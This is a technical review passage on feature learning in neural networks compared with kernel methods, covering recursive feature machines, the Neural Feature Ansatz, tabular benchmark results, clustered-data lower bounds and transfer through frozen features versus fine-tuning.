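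Fort and colleagues did find other evidence that the first few epochs differ from the rest of training. They copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made at the start ended in separate low-error regions, with higher error on the straight line between them, while copies made after two to three epochs ended in the same region. Until about then, ordinary training also beat linearized training even at very low learning rates, so high learning rates can't explain the whole difference.

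### When learning features does harm

Feature learning can also make predictions worse. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that it helps modern architectures classify images but hurts fully connected networks trained on the same data. They attribute this to sparsity, because a network that learns features may rely on relatively few of them. This helps when the target depends on few directions, but not when it is constant or changes smoothly along some directions of the input space. A sum of a few bent units has noticeable bends where the target has none, while a kernel method spreads its prediction over many small bends. For targets of this kind, Petrini and colleagues calculated how the error falls with the number of training examples and found that lazy methods generalize better, even in high dimension.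 Their experiments also showed that learned features can make image predictors less smooth.

Lee and colleagues' fully connected networks don't clearly support this explanation. Averaging several networks removed the kernel's advantage, so initialization noise alone could explain it. The base networks also trained near the lazy regime, where little sparsity could develop. Fully connected networks can also outperform kernels. With augmented data and tuned training, they reached 69.4%, compared with 64.1% for the fully connected kernel in Adlam and colleagues' twentyfold expansion.

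*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* shows exactly when one step of feature learning helps in a much simpler setting. The network has several layers but no nonlinearities, so it can only predict linear functions. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 + γ along one direction v and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. The target is u·x for a unit vector u, with label noise of variance σ², and ρ = u·v measures how well u aligns with v.

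At large width, one gradient step adds a single feature to the kernel:

g(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

Ridge regression on the new kernel then gives exactly the old predictions multiplied by a constant c of at least 1. This can help because a penalty large enough to suppress noise along weak directions shrinks predictions too much along strong ones. For example, a penalty of 1 keeps 95% of the fitted signal along a direction with kernel eigenvalue 20 and 33% along one with eigenvalue 0.5. Multiplying by 1.05 restores the first to 100% and raises the second only to 35%, but it also amplifies any remaining noise.

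The outcome depends on the noise level. Let ψ = N/d be less than 1. The paper proves that one step, with suitable choices of step size and penalty, beats every choice of penalty on the initial features if

(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

With ψ = 0.2, γ = 20 and perfect alignment, the noise variance must be between about 1.7 and 10.8. The signal variance is 21, so the noise variance can be about 8% to 51% of it. With γ = 0.25, the range shrinks to 0.14–0.18.

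A step increases the error when the noise is above the upper limit and the penalty is small. When the noise is below the lower limit, the guarantee does not apply because the initial features may do best with no penalty, and a step has no effect without one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a step may also help outside this range.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if v is perpendicular to u, the step never helps. With noisy labels, the best predictor in these cases uses the initial features with a penalty of σ², and any feature learning increases the error. Gradient descent does help on single-index targets with equal input variances, but there it gains by finding a direction for a nonlinear function. A linear network has no nonlinear function to fit, so it can gain here only through a better trade-off between shrinkage and noise.

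### Large changes and useful changes

Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning, which is how much the features change, from its quality, which is how much the change improves predictions. They measure quality as the tangent kernel's test error minus the network's. To test several measures of strength, they trained networks on real labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Nothing a network learns from shuffled labels can generalize, so a measure that tracks quality should differ between the two cases.

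On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel moved about as far during training with shuffled labels as with real ones, so kernel movement failed this test. On the staircase function, real labels moved the kernel farther than shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly changed the test error.

Göring and colleagues also counted how many of the last layer's leading eigenfunctions it took to account for 95% of the network's own output. A network that has learned features strongly should need only a few. This count didn't distinguish real from shuffled labels on either CIFAR-10 or the staircase. When they compared the eigenfunctions with the target instead of the network's output, the measure closely tracked the test error on the staircase. On real data the target is unknown, so a similar test would need held-out labels.

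Another measure estimates how much of a hidden dimension each feature has to itself. With 20,000 staircase examples and real labels, the first layer showed the expected pattern: a few inputs had their own dimensions and the rest had almost none. This pattern disappeared in deeper layers. The final layer's features looked more concentrated with shuffled labels than with real ones, even though the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with real ones.

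Göring and colleagues' own measure of quality also has a weakness, because a network and its kernel differ in more than their features. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the fully connected base network would score −12 points on this measure, but averaging many such networks raises the score to about zero without changing how any of them learns its features. Vyas and colleagues tested the features more directly by refitting a trained kernel to new examples.

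## Between fixed and learned: adaptive kernels and reused features

Some very wide networks are fixed-feature methods, because training barely changes their tangent features. A kernel method, on the other hand, may learn features if it adjusts its kernel to the labels. The lower bounds on fixed features may not apply to such a method, because they assume that the features can't depend on the labels. Features pretrained on one task and frozen for another are a less clear case, because they depend on the first task's labels but not the second's.

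### A kernel that reweights its inputs

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the recursive feature machine (RFM). It puts an adjustable matrix M inside an ordinary kernel, for example

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))).

M starts as the identity, and the method then repeats two steps:

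1. Fit a kernel predictor f to the labels using K_M.
2. Compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at each training input and set M = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The j-th diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope of f along coordinate j. The next round's kernel therefore gives more weight to coordinates that strongly affect f and less to those that barely do. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes that later versions often take the square root of M.

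Each fit has the closed-form solution of kernel regression, and no step uses back-propagation. But the labels also determine M, so the kernel depends on them from the second round onwards.

### One round with two relevant bits out of fifty

Suppose each input is 50 uniform ±1 bits, the target is x₁x₂, and N = 500. We use the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)² because it keeps the calculation short. When M is the identity, the kernel's features are a constant and the 1,225 products of two different bits. We can remove the constant by centring the labels.

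With a large ridge penalty, the fitted coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is proportional to the average of y xᵢxⱼ over the training examples. This average is 1 for x₁x₂ and typically about ±1/√500, or ±0.045, for every other product. Together, the 1,224 other products contribute a variance of 1,224/500, or 2.4. The predictor is therefore mostly noise, and its error is 0.71 even after the best rescaling. No fixed kernel could do much better, since by the counting argument it can capture at most 500/1,225, or 41%, of the target on average.

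The slopes are much more informative than the predictions. Up to a common factor, the slope along x₁ is x₂ plus 48 noise terms, and its average square is 1 + 48/500, or about 1.10. The slope along x₃ contains only noise terms, so its average square is 49/500, or about 0.098. M therefore gives each relevant bit about 11 times the weight of an irrelevant one.

If we keep only the diagonal of M for simplicity, the new kernel multiplies the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ by MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ. Compared with x₁x₂, products with one relevant bit shrink by a factor of 11, and products with none shrink by a factor of about 125. Refitting the same 500 examples with this kernel reduces the error from 0.71 to about 0.002. The full matrix also has small random entries off the diagonal, which mix relevant bits with irrelevant ones. When these are included, one reweighting reduces the error only to about 0.2.

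Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, ran this kind of test with a Gaussian kernel, five rounds and d = 50. RFM identified the relevant bits of two-bit parities from 500 examples, three-bit parities from 5,000 and four-bit parities from 50,000. There are 230,300 four-bit parities, so by Hsu's bound a fixed kernel with 50,000 examples leaves at least 78% of the variance unexplained, averaged over those parities. RFM is a kernel method in every round, but the bound doesn't apply to the whole procedure.

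RFM also shows delayed generalization, or grokking, as neural networks do. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained it on half of all sums modulo 61, and its accuracy on the other half reached 100% long after it had fitted the training data. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) had already studied grokking in RFM.

However, RFM adapts only a linear transformation of the inputs, and the kernel's basic shape stays the same. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deeper version that alternates between applying the learned matrix and applying untrained random features, so later rounds reweight nonlinear functions of the input.

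### Do trained networks contain the same matrix?

RFM came from the Neural Feature Ansatz, the claim that after training, a layer with weight matrix W has WᵀW proportional to the average outer product of the network's gradients with respect to that layer's inputs, possibly raised to some power. Both matrices describe which input directions matter to the layer. WᵀW measures how strongly the weights amplify a direction, and the gradient matrix measures how strongly the network's output responds to it.

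Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 small classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. It was 0.97 or higher for the first layers of networks that recognised attributes such as smiles or neckties in photographs of faces. On 12 such tasks, the leading eigenvector of RFM's matrix also closely matched that of the network's first layer, although RFM's matrix was computed without using the network. The gradient matrix showed that a network trained to detect lipstick relied on the eyes. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs reduced its accuracy by 27 points, while replacing the lips reduced it by less than 4.

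A high correlation is weaker evidence for the ansatz than it may seem. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives a simple counterexample to the ansatz, using the target max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). A network with two ReLU units can represent this target with W equal to the identity. But both slopes are 1 on the quarter of inputs where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, so the gradient matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries, and no power of it is proportional to the identity. Its square root still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the identity. In one of the paper's experiments, the similarity was already 0.915 before training.

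The proofs cover only special cases. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the ansatz for settings such as a single training example or a single gradient step from zero weights. Tansley and colleagues prove that it holds throughout training for L-layer linear networks whose initial weights are suitably balanced, but with the gradient matrix raised to the power 1/L, so the right power depends on depth.

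Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a relation that always holds when training with weight decay has converged. At that point the loss gradient is zero, so the decay term λW exactly cancels the gradient of the data loss. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input on example i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. For a common family of kernels, they show that this expression and the gradient matrix are sums over the same pairs of examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. When the two sets of weights are nearly proportional, the ansatz holds approximately.

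They also construct a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so these coordinates dominate the gradient matrix. But the network needs its largest weights for x₃x₄, even though that product is zero at nearly all inputs. The gradient matrix's similarity to WᵀW was below 0.07, while the exact relation gave 0.994. So the ansatz is often a good approximation, but it doesn't always hold. RFM's success doesn't depend on it, since the parity calculation above involves no network.

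### Results on tables of data

RFM's main practical use has been on tabular data, where each column is a separate measured quantity or category. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported these average accuracies on the same 121 tasks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| RFM | 85.4% |
| Fixed Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| Fixed tangent kernel | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

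RFM without its reweighting step is the Laplace kernel, so learning the features added 1.6 points. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found a similar gain, from 83.7% to 85.1%, on 120 of these data sets. Both fixed kernels also beat the neural network, so most of RFM's lead over the network doesn't come from feature learning.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends RFM in two ways. It can restrict M to its diagonal, which suits data whose columns have separate meanings. It also uses a tree to split large data sets and fits a separate RFM in each leaf. Each split cuts the data at the median along the leading eigenvector of M. In one example, the target depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. Ordinary RFM identifies all seven coordinates as relevant, while xRFM splits on x₀ and identifies the right three on each side. Among the methods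 compared, xRFM had the lowest error across 100 regression data sets and ranked third across 200 classification data sets.

A larger comparison from November 2026 is less favourable. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a rival model, ranks 99 methods on the 51 data sets of the TabArena benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pairwise comparisons each method won. All except Kumo-Tabular were tuned and averaged over several fits.

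| Method | All | Regression | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained model) | 94.6 | 98.0 | 93.5 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 67.8 | 75.0 | 65.4 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 56.2 | 59.1 | 55.2 |
| xRFM | 53.8 | 63.1 | 50.6 |
| Linear model | 19.3 | 3.1 | 24.9 |

xRFM beats XGBoost on regression but loses to it on classification, and a well-tuned network now beats both. The ranking includes no fixed kernel, so it doesn't show how much reweighting adds. The leading models bring experience from other tables to each new one, which seems to matter more on this benchmark than the choice between a kernel and a network.

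### When every cluster has its own direction

A single matrix M describes which directions matter on average over the whole data set. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can fail, using inputs from K equally likely clusters. For an input in cluster c, K coordinates indicate the cluster, with a 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. Another K coordinates, z₁ to z_K, are independent Gaussians. The target is g(z_c), so only one Gaussian coordinate matters within each cluster.

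Each of the coordinates z₁ to z_K matters in one of the K clusters, so the true gradient matrix gives them all the same weight. Reweighting the kernel with this matrix leaves it rotation-invariant in these coordinates, and it needs on the order of K^q examples to learn the degree-q part of g. If g is bounded, smooth enough and not constant, it has parts of arbitrarily high degree. So if the sample size grows like any fixed power of K, the error of both the original and the reweighted kernel stays above some positive constant.

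The result holds even when RFM is given the exact gradient matrix and any multiple of the identity can be added to it, which lets the kernel keep the coordinates that identify the cluster. But it covers only one fit with that matrix, not the repeated procedure with matrices estimated from data. The constant in the error bound can also be small. If g is tanh, 93% of its variance is linear, so for sample sizes up to order K² the argument shows only that the error is at least about 7% of the variance.

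A network can avoid the problem by assigning hidden units to clusters. For example, the unit max(0, z_c − b − B + B e_c), where e_c is the cluster indicator and B is large, computes max(0, z_c − b) inside cluster c and is almost always off elsewhere. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that if a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial width is fitted with a limit on the total size of its weights, its error goes to zero with on the order of K⁷ examples. For K = 50, that is about 8 × 10¹¹ examples, far more than their experiments needed.

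This guarantee applies to the network that minimises the training error within the weight limit, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. A separate theorem covers only the beginning of training, and assumes unlimited data, infinitesimal steps, very small initial weights and a cubic g. Each hidden unit then turns towards the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and relevant direction, and is equally likely to turn towards any cluster's plane. With 50 clusters, about 430 units are enough to give every cluster at least one with 99% probability. The theorem doesn't show that training goes on to reach a low error, or how many examples it would need. Abedsoltan and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of a similar clustered problem, in which an ordinary network failed to detect the clusters within the polynomial budget that was enough for a network with built-in experts.

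The experiments suggest that training often works. With one or two clusters, RFM did about as well as networks and much better than the fixed kernel. As the number of clusters rose to 50, RFM's lead over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks stayed ahead of both. With 50 clusters, 22% of the active ReLU units were closely aligned with a single cluster, compared with essentially none for randomly oriented weights. Nearly all of these units responded mainly to their own cluster. Fitting a separate RFM to each cluster did better still, but it required knowing which cluster each example came from.

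xRFM's tree fits separate models to different parts of the data, but it may not help here. The true gradient matrix has K equal leading eigenvalues, so the first split would follow an arbitrary relevant direction and cut through the clusters instead of separating them.

### Freezing features and using them again

Pretrained networks offer another way to get features that suit a task. A linear probe freezes a trained network and fits a new linear output to its hidden features. Fine-tuning continues to adjust the trained weights on the new task. If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, it amounts to regression on the network's tangent features at those weights, which include all the probe's features and many more.

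We can compare the probe and the tangent features by reusing a network trained on x₁x₂ with 50 input bits. Suppose training has left each hidden unit with nonzero weights only on bits 1 and 2. The probe can then fit only functions of these two bits, and it can fit all of them if the units supply four linearly independent features. The tangent features also include the derivatives with respect to the zero weights, aⱼs′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)xᵢ, which are functions of bits 1 and 2 multiplied by one other bit. Altogether, the tangent features span at most 4 + 4 × 48 = 196 dimensions.

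| Second target | Linear probe | Fine-tuning with small weight changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ | exact, from a few examples | exact, from about 200 examples |
| x₁x₃ | no better than predicting zero | exact, from about 200 examples |
| x₃x₄ | no better than predicting zero | no better than predicting zero |

On x₁ + x₂, the probe does better because it has fewer weights to fit. With label noise of variance 1 and 2,000 examples, least squares has an error of about 0.002 on 4 features and about 0.1 on 196. On x₁x₃, the probe's features lack the third bit, and more examples can't supply it. On x₃x₄, learning is difficult even with larger weight changes, because the average gradient on the weights for bits 3 and 4 is zero at the start. Fine-tuning has to find the new bits almost from scratch.

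A real network usually keeps some of its random initial weights, so it discards less than this one. But it can still learn features that don't suit a second task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on images that each combined a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit, either of which revealed the label. The network relied mainly on the digits, so its features would probably work poorly for recognising the photographs alone.

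Sometimes the frozen features contain the right information in a form that a linear probe can't use. If the features are x₁ and x₂ and the new label is their product, this is the XOR problem, and the probe can't do better than a constant. A nonlinear method on the same two features solves it easily. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends RFM as a probe when the label depends nonlinearly on a few directions in the features or on more than one of them. Abedsoltan and colleagues found something similar on their clustered data when they froze a trained network, used its hidden activity to sort inputs into clusters, and fitted a separate RFM in each. This did much better than a single RFM and came close to RFMs that used the true clusters.

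More labels tend to favour fine-tuning because they provide the data needed to learn the extra features. By contrast, Vyas and colleagues found that a frozen kernel improves only slowly with more data. Fine-tuning can also correct features that were frozen too early, as Allen-Zhu and Li saw in their image classifier.

### Why the lower bounds still hold

For the second task, a frozen network is a fixed list of features, so the counting argument applies in full. If the network has learned from an earlier task which ten of 50 bits matter, 252 features are enough to represent every five-bit parity of those ten bits. Averaged over all five-bit parities of the 50 bits, however, the same features capture only 0.012% of the variance, which is the maximum the bound allows.

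Frozen features succeed because people choose a second task that shares structure with the first, rather than drawing one at random from the whole class. The labels of the first task have already been used to find that structure. In the 2022 transfer theorem for polynomials, for instance, only the first task needs a number of examples that depends on d.
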